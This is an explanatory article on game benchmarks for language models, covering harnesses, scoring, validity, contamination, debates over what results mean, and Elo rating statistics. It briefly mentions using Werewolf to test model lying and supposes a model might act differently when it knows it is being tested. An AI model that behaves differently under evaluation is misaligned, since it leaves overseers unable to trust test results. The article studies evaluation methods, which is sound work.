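# Strategic games as benchmarks for language models: what the results measure and how they are checked

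## What a game benchmark consists of

A language model is a program that reads and writes text, and a benchmark is a standard procedure for scoring and comparing such programs. Most of these benchmarks are lists of questions with known answers. A game benchmark scores a model by its results or progress in one or more games. The model may play chess against another model, bluff at poker, govern a civilisation for three hundred turns, or hide its role in Werewolf, a party game in which a secret minority tries to eliminate the other players before being voted out.

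Interest in game benchmarks grew out of two complaints about tests made of fixed questions. A model trained on the internet may already have been trained on the answers, and once the best models score near 100%, the test can't be used to rank them. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* gave both as reasons for the August 2025 launch of Game Arena, a public platform where models play each other. A game has a clear result, and it gets harder as the opponents improve.

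Every game benchmark needs a game, software that connects the model to it, and a rule that turns what happened into a score. Nearly all also need an opponent. Changing any one of these can make the same model look much stronger or weaker.

### One move, from board to reply

The software that connects the model to the game is called the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the code that wraps around a model and controls how it runs, by building the prompts, processing the answers, keeping track of the state and calling any outside tools. In most game benchmarks the model receives and returns text, so the harness has to translate the game's state into text and the model's answer into a move.

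In chess on Game Arena, for example, a rules program keeps track of the position. On the model's turn, the harness writes out the position in Forsyth-Edwards Notation, a one-line code for where the pieces stand, and adds the list of moves so far. The prompt then names the model's colour and tells it to play its strongest legal move, reason step by step and finish with "Final Answer: X", where X is a move in ordinary chess notation. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) prints the prompt in full. The prompt includes the move list because some earlier models misread the position code but followed the list well. It asks for the strongest move because a model might otherwise reasonably take the task to be a friendly game.

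In one sample prompt, Black has king, rook and pawn against a bare king, and rook to h5 is checkmate. The prompt doesn't mark this move, so the model has to find it from a short string of letters and digits and a history of 54 moves. If the model answers "Rh5", the harness accepts the move even without the checkmate symbol, the rules program confirms that it is legal, and the game ends.

If the model names an illegal move, the harness adds a single line saying that the move was not legal and asking for another. It doesn't explain why or list alternatives. The model gets three retries and loses the game if all of them fail. Poker on the same platform is more lenient. After two illegal replies in a row, the harness checks on the model's behalf, or folds if there is a bet to meet. In Werewolf, a model that keeps sending unreadable replies only forfeits its turn.

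Other benchmarks give the model more help. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) lets the model ask for the board, ask for the legal moves, or make a move, but does not show it the history of the game. A model loses if it fails three times in a row to produce a valid action, or if ten exchanges pass without a move. *Game Reasoning Arena* (Cipolina-Kun, Nezhurina and Jitsev, 2025) puts the legal actions in the prompt. In its version of Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards, a player holding the jack sees the betting so far, the size of the pot and two numbered options, check or bet. The reply must be a structured record with one field for the reasoning and one for the chosen number.

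These details matter because weaker models often give illegal replies. In *LUDOBENCH* (2026), a test built on the dice game Ludo, six models made illegal moves at rates from under 1% to about 40%. One model erred on only 4% of positions overall but on 43% of those where the roll would carry a piece past the finishing square. In the chess games of Kolasani and colleagues, models without special training in reasoning lost an average of 71.9% of their games by failing to follow the harness's instructions, compared with 24.4% for reasoning models.

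Replies can also be invalid for different reasons. *ChessArena* (2025) counts unreadable replies separately from illegal moves. The errors of OpenAI's o3 were almost entirely in format. In the standard mode, without a list of legal moves, 51.1% of its replies were unreadable and 1.6% named an illegal move. GPT-4.1 had more trouble with the rules. In the fast "blitz" mode, 18.4% of its replies named illegal moves, and giving it a list of legal moves reduced that to 1.6%.

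A model can still play badly when it is restricted to legal moves. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026) tested two small models on a new strategy game. When the models answered in free text, their replies were malformed or illegal in about 98% of roughly 3,000 decisions each, and neither won a game. When the harness let them choose only among legal moves, these errors disappeared, but they still lost most of their games to a player that picked moves at random.

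### Opponents and scoring rules

A random player is a surprisingly informative baseline. Of the 44 models that Kolasani and colleagues rank against it over 30 games each, only reasoning models scored above 50%. The stronger ones then played Dragon 1, a chess engine with 25 skill settings. The lowest setting is rated roughly 250 Elo, and each further step adds another 125. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their expected score against each other. On that scale, o3 at its low reasoning setting rated about 758, slightly above the average player on the website chess.com.

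Matches between models rank them but don't show how well any of them plays by outside standards. To measure that, a benchmark needs a fixed program or a human baseline, meaning the scores of people who took the same test under comparable conditions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks of all kinds and found that only 32.4% included a comparison with people.

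Some tests have no opponent. *LUDOBENCH* presents single positions and checks how often the model picks the same move as a reference program. In a single-player adventure game such as Pokémon, the natural score is how far the model gets.

The scoring rule looks like the dullest part of the design and can reorder the table. Kolasani and colleagues score a set of games as

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{games}}$$

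so that a draw is worth half a win. Against the random player, DeepSeek-R1 won 23.3% of its games, drew 16.7% and lost 60% through errors in following instructions, which works out at 32%. Qwen2.5-Max won none at all. It drew 96.7% of its games, which lasted 197 half-moves on average against a cap of 200, and so scored 48%. Whether a model that shuffles pieces until time runs out is better at chess than one that sometimes delivers mate and often breaks the format is a matter of what the benchmark is for. The formula settles it silently.

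A benchmark can also score individual moves. Kolasani and colleagues use Stockfish, a very strong chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning before and after each move, and count a fall of 30 percentage points or more as a blunder. By that measure, GPT-4.1-mini blundered on 31.3% of its moves and o4-mini, at medium reasoning, on 4.2%. Poker benchmarks usually count the money won per hundred hands. In Werewolf, the two sides have different powers and chances of winning, so a fair score has to account for the role each model played.

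### The games

Classic board and card games are the oldest source of games for benchmarks. They differ in how much players can see and whether chance is involved, and both differences matter for testing. In chess and Connect Four, both players see everything. Poker has imperfect information, which means that players cannot see everything relevant, such as the opponent's cards. Chance enters some games through dice or shuffled decks. Models can be measured against strong programs for the classic games, but they have also been trained on the vast literature about them.

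Long strategy and role-playing games require hundreds of turns of management. Two separate benchmarks, both named *CivBench*, use games from the Civilization series. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use multiplayer Civilization V. Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) use Civilization VI, where one game can run past 300 turns and take thousands of tool calls.

Such length delays the consequences of decisions. A science victory in Civilization VI requires research and production over most of the game before the first space project can start, and the harm from a poor early choice appears many turns later. Long games also require many decisions that depend on one another. A plan of 300 steps with a 1% chance of failure at each would succeed about one time in twenty. Mistakes in real games are less often fatal, but small ones still accumulate. Opponents also change how they play. Game Arena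 deals poker in runs of 100 hands, shows each model the full record and reveals both players' cards after every hand, so that each can adapt to the other's habits. A harness without memory would ruin such a test, but it does less harm in chess, because the best move depends only on the position on the board.

In games of negotiation and deception, such as Diplomacy and Werewolf, much of the play consists of talk. *SidConArena* (2026) uses a bargaining game in which deals can leave everyone better off. For testing reasoning in *GTBench*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) preferred games with bare rules, arguing that a fluent model might do well in a social game without reasoning well.

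To avoid the published literature, some designers pick obscure games, and others use procedural generation, in which a program creates new games or positions from random seeds. *GENSTRAT* (2026), for instance, generates betting games this way and can produce harder ones when the current set becomes too easy.

In some tests, the model writes a program to play the game and makes no moves itself. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates such programs on 19 held-out games and on 360 more built from rules on Wikipedia, including Achi, an alignment game from Ghana played on a three-by-three board. Success in these tests depends on programming ability as well as insight into games.

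### How to judge a score

Reliability is how closely a score would be reproduced if someone tested the same model again. Andrews and colleagues collected 23 complete games of Civilization VI from four families of models, and only three were wins, far too few to rank the models. Thirty games of chess are not many either, because a match of that length between two equal players who never draw ends 18–12 or more lopsided about 36% of the time.

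A perfectly repeatable score may still measure the wrong thing. Abilities such as strategic reasoning are constructs, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains as quantities that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is said to measure. When half of o3's chess replies are unreadable, its results reflect formatting as much as chess ability. Bean and colleagues recommend retries to help separate the two. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed came with any evidence of construct validity.

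A score has predictive validity if it forecasts an outcome that wasn't used to compute it. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues write that the abilities behind chess and poker apply directly to work such as financial strategy and supply-chain planning. That may be true, but showing it requires comparing poker results with results in finance or logistics, however many hands are played.

Convergent validity is the extent to which different measures of the same ability agree. If chess, poker and Werewolf all measured a single strategic skill, they should rank models in much the same order, yet on Game Arena Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first in chess and Werewolf and eighth of ten in poker. Similar rankings would not prove that the games measure the same skill, because some models may be better at nearly everything. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53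 models on 56 benchmarks and found that rankings on tests of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often correlated as strongly as rankings on tests of the same capability.

Contamination is the presence of a test's content or solutions in a model's training data. This can include the answers to a list of questions or, for chess, centuries of opening theory. On Game Arena, the models all favoured the Sicilian Defence as an opening. Weaker models made most of their illegal moves later in the game, which Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute partly to memorised openings.

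A test is saturated when top models score so high that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires the leading models (by default the top five) to be statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the test allows. Tic-tac-toe saturates quickly because two competent players always draw. The random chess player was already of little use for testing o3, which won all 30 games at its medium setting. A stronger opponent makes room to measure improvement again, which is the main appeal of having models play each other.

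### From AlphaZero to the public arenas

Computers reached the top level in many games well before language models could play them. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. AlphaZero, which DeepMind described in full in 2018, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, and became stronger than any human at all three. Libratus and Pluribus reached that level in poker. Meta's CICERO reached human level in Diplomacy in 2022 by combining a language model with a separate system for strategic reasoning. Engineers had designed or trained these systems for the games they played. A general-purpose language model relies on whatever it learned about a game in its general training, and in August 2025 Google had no doubt that the specialised engines would still beat every leading model.

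Researchers were already testing language models on suites of several games in 2023. Two suites from 2024 were designed to cover many different kinds of game, though their results are now out of date. For one of them, Duan and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4 and Llama-3-70b on ten games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Kuhn poker and a blind auction. For most games, the opponents were a random player and a search program that simulated 1,000 continuations before each move. Each pairing played 50 matches, and each side moved first in half of them. The models almost always lost to the search program in games without hidden information or chance, but they were competitive in games with hidden information or dice.

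*GAMEBENCH* (Costarelli, Allen and colleagues, 2024) uses nine less-known games, including Santorini, Hive and Sea Battle, for which the researchers knew of no published strategy guides or dedicated strategy forums. GPT-4 without step-by-step prompting had a lower overall rating than random play, and the human baseline had the highest. Both results are tentative, because GPT-4's rating depended heavily on a few very bad games and the human baseline came from very few matches played by one person, with a friend's help in Codenames. The models already knew the games' rules, and the researchers could not tell whether the models had also seen strategy advice.

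Since 2025 the field has moved towards ongoing competitions and much longer games. Game Arena opened with a chess exhibition among eight models and later added poker and Werewolf. *Lmgame-Bench* (Hu et al., 2026) tested 13 models with standardised prompts and safeguards against contamination. Among other weaknesses, the models had trouble reading the state of a game from images. The Civilization VI benchmark uses no images. Models play through 76 text-based tools, over the same kind of connection that companies use to link models to their own software, and they receive most information about the game world only if they request it.

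## Three views on what game results are worth

People who build and study game benchmarks disagree widely about what it shows when a model rises in a chess or Werewolf ranking. Google DeepMind takes success at games as evidence of general ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, mostly uses games to test particular skills. Critics think game results tend to mislead. These views overlap, because several critics object only to the games in use and have proposed others.

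### Games as tests of general ability

Google's case starts from a problem with the alternatives. Besides lists of fixed questions, there are tests in which people compare the answers of different models and pick the better one. When it launched Game Arena, Google granted that such tests get round memorised answers and saturation, but objected that they depend on taste. A match between two models is also different every time, and nobody has to judge it. The rest of the argument goes roughly like this:

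1. The rules settle who won, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.
2. The test gets harder as the opponents get better, so models can't outgrow it.
3. Winning takes strategic reasoning, long-term planning and adaptation to an intelligent opponent.
4. Hard problems in science and business call for similar thinking.
5. Winning at games is therefore a sign of general problem-solving ability.

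Stockfish plays chess far better than any human and can do nothing else, so winning at chess doesn't require general ability. Google answers that nobody built language models for any particular game, so if one plays well, the skill presumably comes from abilities it also uses elsewhere. Google DeepMind's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) adds that language models don't search through millions of positions as an engine does. They rely on pattern recognition to narrow down the moves worth considering, which Kelly compares to human play, and their written reasoning refers to king safety and pawn structure. The vocabulary is weak evidence, since a model that had merely absorbed chess books would use it too.

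Chess also leaves out much of what makes real decisions hard, because both players see the whole board. Kelly gives this as the reason for adding poker and Werewolf in February 2026, and says that chess tests reasoning, Werewolf tests social deduction and poker tests risk management. Werewolf players have to communicate, negotiate and cope with ambiguity, which Kelly describes as the same capabilities AI agents need when they work with people in companies. Werewolf is also useful for safety research, because a lab can test how well a model detects lies as a villager and tells them as a werewolf without harming real people.

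Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, went further in a statement that Kelly quoted, calling the games "objective measures of a wide range of real-world skills". Who won a game is objective, but inferring that the winner of a Werewolf game would negotiate well in an office requires evidence beyond the rules of Werewolf.

Some people at Google DeepMind accept that games differ from life in this respect, so they are looking for bigger games. Moufarek and Bolton (2026) write in *From Atari to EVE Online* that the real world "doesn't come with scores and rule books". Their new research partnership centres on EVE Online, a space simulation in which thousands of players have traded, fought and formed alliances in one shared universe since 2003. The game should require memory over very long periods, planning over months or years, and learning new skills without losing old ones. The work begins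 in an offline copy of the game, away from live players.

Moufarek and Bolton also point out that AlphaFold, which helped solve protein structure prediction, built on DeepMind's work on games. That is a good argument for research with games, but it doesn't show that a model's score in a game predicts how well the same model will do in a laboratory.

The most ambitious version of the general-ability argument comes from *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which proposes testing machines on "all conceivable human games", meaning every game that people have designed, or could design, for other people to play. They reason that many species learn through play, and that people invent and pass on games that let them practice for the challenges of their lives, from planning a campaign to reading someone's intentions. If so, the full set of games contains practice for nearly every human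 skill. A system that could learn any of these games as well as a typical person, given the same time to play, would then have the range of abilities that people need.

Nobody can test a model on infinitely many games, so the conclusion depends on the sample. Ying and colleagues want a sample that reflects how likely people are to create and spread each game. Their first version contains 100 small games modelled on popular titles from Apple's App Store and the games shop Steam. They chose games that a person can play within a few minutes, that produce a numerical score, and that don't require much specialised knowledge (they gave poker as an example of a game that does). These criteria are sensible for a practical test, but they exclude long campaigns and games that reward years of study. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the set covers only casual digital games. The best of the seven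 models they tested scored 8.5% of the human median, which is better evidence of what those models lacked than of what a high score would have meant.

### Civilization as a test of governing

In *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke*, Wilkinson (2026) describes turning to games after being disappointed by a quiz. Wilkinson, who builds AI for governments at the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, had written GovBench, a set of 3,497 multiple-choice questions on British legislation, parliamentary procedure and government guidance. Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small Google model, scored 94% without any extra training, and GPT-5 scored 99.26%. Wilkinson concluded that the quiz measured recall. A model that answers questions about parliamentary procedure correctly may still be no help to someone who has to follow it.

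Wilkinson argues that governing means keeping to a plan over hundreds of decisions, noticing when circumstances have changed, and adjusting the plan. Playing Civilization VI requires the same skills. The effects of small early choices, such as where to found a city, compound over the game. Its systems interact, so a decision in one area can cause trouble in another much later, much as a health policy might contribute to a housing crisis in fifteen years. Rivals have their own aims, and the player has to work out which of six ways to win to pursue. Wilkinson concludes that watching a model play shows whether it can reason strategically, while asking it questions about strategy does not.

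The essay's main example is a game the agent lost. Midway through, the agent had a dominant trade network and alliances on every border, and was close to a diplomatic victory. But over about a hundred turns, French culture had spread into every city on the map, and by the time the agent noticed, it had no peaceful way to respond. On turn 305 it destroyed Toulouse with two nuclear devices. France still won, by a different route from the one the agent was trying to block.

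Wilkinson attributes such failures to what the essay calls the sensorium effect. A human player sees the minimap, the notifications and the moving armies all at once, while the agent learns only what it asks for. The overview it can request is four lines of text, and it doesn't know about an enemy soldier two tiles from a city until it requests a list of units. In another game, France spread Catholicism for 76 turns while the agent, playing as India, built up its science. The agent had tools for tracking religion and standing instructions to use them.

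The comparison with government is suggestive but loose. Officials warn a minister about problems without being asked, so the agent's failure to notice problems is partly due to its interface. Civilization also defines victory, whereas people in politics often disagree about what counts as success. A player who is sure that France is about to win knows exactly what has gone wrong, but most governments don't know this about a failing policy.

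Wilkinson's benchmark is the CivBench for Civilization VI, not the one by Chen and colleagues. Andrews and colleagues, with Wilkinson as joint first author, later presented Wilkinson's benchmark in a paper that claims much less than the essay. They call their games a pilot and report that agents checked how close anyone was to victory only every 30 to 75 turns, although the agents' instructions recommended every 20, and often failed to carry out plans they had just written down. The paper describes both as departures from guidance and does not infer that the models were incapable of doing better.

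### One skill at a time

That kind of restraint can be a policy for game benchmarks in general. If the designer removes the other likely reasons for doing well or badly, a game can test a particular skill, and its scores are evidence about that skill. Claims about the results should be limited to that skill, because the design doesn't support broader ones.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) examines whether a model can improve at an unfamiliar task by doing it repeatedly. This matters because a model that can do this could learn on the job, but could also pick up dangerous abilities after release that earlier tests would have missed. Epoch calls learning a game a "reasonable proxy" for these more important kinds of learning, arguing that working something out from scratch is much the same in a game, a new job or a scientific problem.

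To test whether models learn over repeated attempts, Epoch wanted a game that they would start out playing badly, with nothing obvious to stop them improving. The game should be fairly obscure, so that models don't already know it from training. It should also mix tactics with longer-term strategy, because models were already good at short puzzles, and it should work in text, so that trouble with images doesn't explain a low score. Epoch chose Earthborne Rangers, a card-based wilderness adventure, and saw little sign of learning over as many as 30 attempts.

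Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) describes the broader significance of chess as low but gives three reasons to test models on it. The puzzles plausibly draw on spatial reasoning and planning, they are cheap to make and run, and the best score was still below 40% in December 2025. Only the first reason, which Epoch qualifies with "plausibly", concerns what the puzzles measure.

Others apply the same approach to how people and machines learn the workings of a new environment. For example, *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025) recommends new games for measuring how quickly a machine can form a world model, an internal representation of an environment used to predict what an action will do. The paper argues that the designers of earlier tests, including some that change the rules between tasks, rarely checked whether a player needed a new world model at all, or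 how efficiently it built one.

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning tests, counts actions for a similar reason. Its ARC-AGI-3 is a set of handmade games whose rules players have to discover for themselves. If one player finishes a level in 50 actions and another needs 500, a score based only on success rates them equally, although the first made far better use of what it saw. In *Measuring AGI*, the foundation's president, Kamradt (2025), applies this reasoning to agents that play Pokémon. Kamradt argues that progress through a familiar game doesn't establish general intelligence, because a test should measure how efficiently a system acquires unfamiliar skills compared with people. But ARC Prize also makes the broader claim that "Intelligence is efficiency", which treats a count of actions as a measure of intelligence as a whole.

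A poker result could also be reported narrowly, as evidence of how well a model bets with hidden cards against a given set of opponents. That would be easier to defend than a claim about real-world decisions. Narrow claims still involve some inference, though. Epoch calls its game a proxy because it cares about something other than the game, and a model that learns nothing from thirty rounds of Earthborne Rangers might still learn a job quite well from a colleague who explained its mistakes.

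### Why critics think games mislead

The objections predate today's benchmarks. In 2019 OpenAI Five, a system for the team battle game Dota 2, beat a professional team twice and won 99.4% of its games against the public. Three years later, an OpenAI spokesperson told the technology news site VentureBeat that the lab wasn't using games as benchmarks "as much anymore" and was moving to other areas, including natural language. VentureBeat's report included opinions from across the field.

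Richard Socher, a former chief scientist at Salesforce, thought people wrongly expect whatever is hard for humans to be hard for computers, and that a program that mastered chess "just got good at chess". Luca Weihs of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence objected that games are abstract and relatively simple, and that even the best game-playing systems adapted badly to anything new. A system that played StarCraft II at expert level couldn't play a similar game competently, and slight changes to StarCraft itself made the system play worse. OpenAI Five had learned only 16 of Dota's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it.

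Bryan Catanzaro of Nvidia, which sells hardware for games, disagreed. He valued games because they have the clear rules and objectives that the real world lacks. Noam Brown, then at Meta, said their value depended on the game. Simple programs have beaten people at Counter-Strike, a team shooting game, since the 1990s, even though it seems to require cooperation, long-term planning and reasoning about what the other side is doing out of sight. The programs win because fast reflexes and accurate aim are a large advantage. Brown thought a game makes a good benchmark if the techniques needed to play it well are harder for machines than for people.

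Much of the 2022 criticism was aimed at systems trained on an enormous scale for a single game. OpenAI Five played the equivalent of 180 years of Dota every day for weeks. General language models haven't trained that way, so part of the criticism doesn't apply to them. Some of the critics' suggestions have since become benchmarks. Socher was curious about games that would make a system bluff through language, as Werewolf now does. François Chollet, a Google engineer at the time, proposed the reasoning test ARC, whose latest version consists of games.

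More recent critics make other arguments. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, starts from the structure of games. A well-structured problem has a starting point, a set of permitted moves and a definite way to tell whether a solution works. Chess is well structured, but many everyday problems are not. If rising seas threaten Venice, someone has to decide whether the problem is carbon emissions, the height of the city or the lack of a flood barrier, and there is no set of permitted moves to choose from. Deciding how to frame the problem is a large part of solving it. A game's designer has done that part before the model starts, so even perfect play doesn't show whether the model could have done it.

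Roitblat also argues that inferring general intelligence from success at a game is a logical fallacy, known as affirming the consequent. Even if any model with general intelligence would win a certain game, a model without it could also win by using a method that works only for that game.

The fallacy lies in treating the win as proof. It may still be evidence, and how strong it is depends on how often models without the general ability would win. Writing $G$ for having the ability and $W$ for winning, the odds change as follows:

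$$\frac{P(G\mid W)}{P(\text{not }G\mid W)}=\frac{P(W\mid G)}{P(W\mid \text{not }G)}\times\frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not }G)}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a model with the ability being tested would win 90% of the time. If a model without it would win 10% of the time, one win multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by nine. If memorised strategy lets a model without the ability win 80% of the time, one win raises those odds by only an eighth. Low scores are easier to interpret in principle, because bad play rules out any skill that would guarantee good play. In practice, a model can also lose because the test harness failed to parse its replies.

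This is why the critics care so much about strategy guides in the training data. Andrews and colleagues accept that their models may have seen advice on Civilization, but reply that the models still have to adapt to each game because the situation is new and much of it is hidden. Their reply is more convincing for a 300-turn game on a new map than it would be for a chess opening.

Some of the skill can also come from the harness. NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* describes a paper in which Julian Togelius and colleagues argue that language models often succeed at well-known games with the help of elaborate game-specific software that reads the state, manages memory and carries out actions. Performance drops sharply without it. Togelius and colleagues still want games to remain central to testing AI, provided that the tests use many games that are new to the system. By their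 standard, a system should learn a new game from scratch in about the time a skilled person would take, perhaps tens of hours.

They also compare programming to a game because it has clear rules, definite goals and quick feedback, and they attribute language models' success at it to extensive training. This comparison poses a problem for the wider case against games, because programming is valuable work, so a task can have closed rules and a given goal and still be worth measuring.

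A separate complaint is that games are too far removed from real work. *Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)* (2025) criticises two benchmarks built on crafting and survival for requiring a lot of game-specific knowledge while corresponding to no real task, and calls the long-popular suite of Atari games saturated and far removed from real-world domains. It offers another simulation instead, which uses amusement parks to model business decisions. This is a reasonable response, but someone still has to show that models that manage the simulated parks well also make good decisions elsewhere.

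Weak evidence of this sort is also common outside games. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Nearly half of the benchmarks that defined what they were measuring used a contested definition. Bean and colleagues warn that tests poorly linked to the abilities they are meant to measure can misdirect research and policy, and they advise breaking a broad ability into parts and measuring each separately. Google's "general problem-solving intelligence" is a broad ability of this kind.

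Finally, games make good entertainment. In The Verge's *Why video games and board games aren't a good measure of AI* (2019), Chollet said that researchers would be doing something else if the public weren't interested in such milestones. The publicity around Game Arena partly supports his complaint. Its opening chess exhibition was a knockout tournament, and its poker launch came with three days of livestreams featuring the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura and well-known poker players. Google keeps these events separate from its rankings, which it bases on more than a hundred matches between each pair of models. Publicity doesn't make those rankings wrong, but it can influence which games a lab chooses. A game's public appeal has little to do with what it measures, but Mike Cook, a game designer and AI researcher at Queen Mary University of London, told VentureBeat that a good target has to be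 familiar to people who don't play games and feel meaningful to beat.

### What would favour each view

The views lead to different expectations, and researchers can test most of them:

- If models keep their places when they play again and when someone changes the harness, that favours Google's view that the scores describe the models, whereas a reshuffled table favours the critics.
- If models that are strong at famous games are also strong at new ones of similar difficulty, general ability becomes the better explanation of their success, and if they fall back sharply, memorised strategy does.
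- Epoch's narrower approach gains support if a score follows the skill its designers had in mind and hardly moves when they change incidental features such as the format of replies.
- If a model's conduct in Werewolf matches its conduct in ordinary work, Kelly's case for the game as a safety test is sound, but if the model behaves differently because it knows it is playing, the critics are right to distrust the result.
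- Game rankings that forecast performance in real jobs better than ordinary benchmarks do would favour the general-ability view, while rankings that forecast only closely related tasks would favour Epoch's.
- If training on games makes a model better at unrelated tasks, games exercise something general, and if the gains stay inside the game, Socher's remark about chess applies to language models too.

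## How match results become ratings

Thirty-nine models make 741 possible pairs, and some pairs may have played dozens of times while others never have. Most benchmarks in which models play each other therefore reduce the results to one rating per model. Game Arena has documented its ratings unusually well. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the current system and gives its standings for November 2026.

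### Elo and Bradley-Terry

The expected score that an Elo difference predicts is the average number of points per game, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. If players $i$ and $j$ have ratings $R_i$ and $R_j$, the expected score of $i$ is

$$E_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}$$

Two players with equal ratings are each expected to score 50%. A player with a lead of 100 points is expected to score about 64%, rising to 76% with a lead of 200 and 91% with a lead of 400. These predictions depend only on the difference between the ratings, so adding 1,000 to every rating doesn't change them. LMArena, which ranks chatbots by people's votes, adds 1,000 to put its ratings in the range familiar from chess. Its *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* calls this rescaling "purely cosmetic".

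Chess federations adjust a player's rating as new results come in, which makes sense for people, who improve and decline. A particular version of a language model doesn't change between games, so the order of its results carries no information. Benchmarks can use all the results at once, usually with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each player a strength $\gamma$ and assumes that

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i+\gamma_j},\qquad R_i=400\log_{10}\gamma_i$$

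The second equation converts strengths into Elo ratings, and combining the two equations gives the Elo formula again. A program then searches for the strengths that make the observed results most probable.

A single fit can rate players who never played each other. Suppose A wins 15 of 20 games against B, B wins 15 of 20 against C, and A and C don't play. The odds were 3 to 1 in both matches, so strengths of 9, 3 and 1 for A, B and C fit the results exactly. The model predicts that A would beat C nine times in ten. On the Elo scale, A is rated 191 points above B and 382 above C.

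Now suppose A and C do play 20 games, and A wins only 12. No set of strengths can reproduce all three results. The best fit puts A 86 points above B, and B 86 points above C. This gives A an expected score of 62% against B and 73% against C, but A actually scored 75% and 60%. A rating table shows only the fitted ratings, not these differences.

### How many games it takes

If a model scores a share $p$ of the points in $n$ games without draws, the usual 95% interval for its true expected score is roughly

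$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A model with a real lead of 100 Elo points is expected to score 64%. If it scores exactly that, the confidence interval after 20 games runs from about 43% to 85%, or anywhere from a 50-point deficit to a 300-point lead. After 100 games it runs from 55% to 73%. The better model is then fairly clear, but its lead could still be anything from about 30 to 175 points. Halving the interval takes four times as many games, and measuring the lead to within 10 points either way would take about 5,000.

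Four-game knockout matches are much too short to identify the stronger model reliably. With a 100-point rating lead and no draws, the stronger model wins the match about 55% of the time and ties 2–2 another 32%. If one extra game settles ties, it advances 75% of the time overall. A model with a 100-point lead over all seven of its rivals would win a three-round knockout event only about 42% of the time.

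Game Arena's opening chess exhibition in August 2025 used this format, with up to four games per match and 2.5 points enough to advance, according to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*. Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess* reported that OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi K2, o4-mini and finally xAI's Grok 4, each by 4–0. A model has a one in sixteen chance of winning four decisive games in a row against an equal opponent, so the final alone was weak evidence that o3 was better than Grok 4. The twelve straight wins are strong evidence that o3 was better than its three opponents taken together, but o3 never played Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took third place.

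The ranking came from separate games between every pair of models. Google had announced more than a hundred games per pair, but the organisers later described "40+ matches per pairing", as quoted in Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*. The list gave estimated human ratings of 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4. That gap implies an expected score of 84% for o3, so if no games were drawn, o3 would win 4–0 about half the time. The exhibition result was therefore unsurprising given the ranking, but it could not have replaced the separate games.

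### What the zero point means

Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked chess player, put Grok 4 at about 800 and o3 at about 1200, The Independent's *Grok vs OpenAI* reported. His estimates are 500 to 600 points below the official ones, but the gap between the two models is fairly similar in both.

Games between models show only how far apart their ratings are. To set the ratings themselves, models must also play opponents with known ratings, such as the engine Dragon 1 in the tests by Kolasani and colleagues. The results then depend on how closely the engine's ratings match human ratings.

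Each single-game table currently on Game Arena sets its lowest-rated model to zero. Gemini 4 Carbon's chess rating of 1,648 in November 2026 is therefore its lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 and can't be compared with a chess club rating. Likewise, o3's rating of 931 in the same table doesn't mean it has become worse since 2025. Adding Carbon's 717-point lead over o3 to o3's official estimate of 1,686 would put Carbon at about 2,400, the level of an international master. Adding it to Carlsen's estimate of o3's rating would give about 1,900, the level of a good club player and almost 500 points lower. Both calculations assume that o3 played equally well on both occasions.

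### Seats, cards and repeated games

The player who moves first often has an advantage. In Connect Four, which Game Arena calls Four in a Row, the first player can force a win with perfect play. In Dark Hex, players try to connect two sides of a board without seeing each other's stones, and the first mover won 61.6% of 2,424 games on Kaggle. That advantage is equivalent to an 82-point rating lead, so a model that went first more often would look stronger than it is. To correct for this, Game Arena schedules such games in pairs with the same random starting conditions, and each model plays once from each side.

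Replaying a poker deal with the seats swapped can remove some of the luck of the cards. Softmax, which runs a poker ladder for players driven by language models, uses each shuffled deck for two hands and rotates the seats in between. Suppose A holds a pair of aces against B's pair of kings and wins 40 chips. In the second hand, B holds the aces and wins 30. A finishes ten chips ahead, and better cards can't explain the difference because each player held the aces once. Some luck remains, since a model may bet differently with the same cards another time.

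Taking the pairing into account has a modest benefit on Game Arena. When Plomecka and colleagues did this, the interval for the difference between two models became about 10% narrower in poker and 12% narrower in Bargaining, a game in which players divide objects without knowing their value to the other player. In poker, playing about 23% more games would have narrowed the interval by the same amount.

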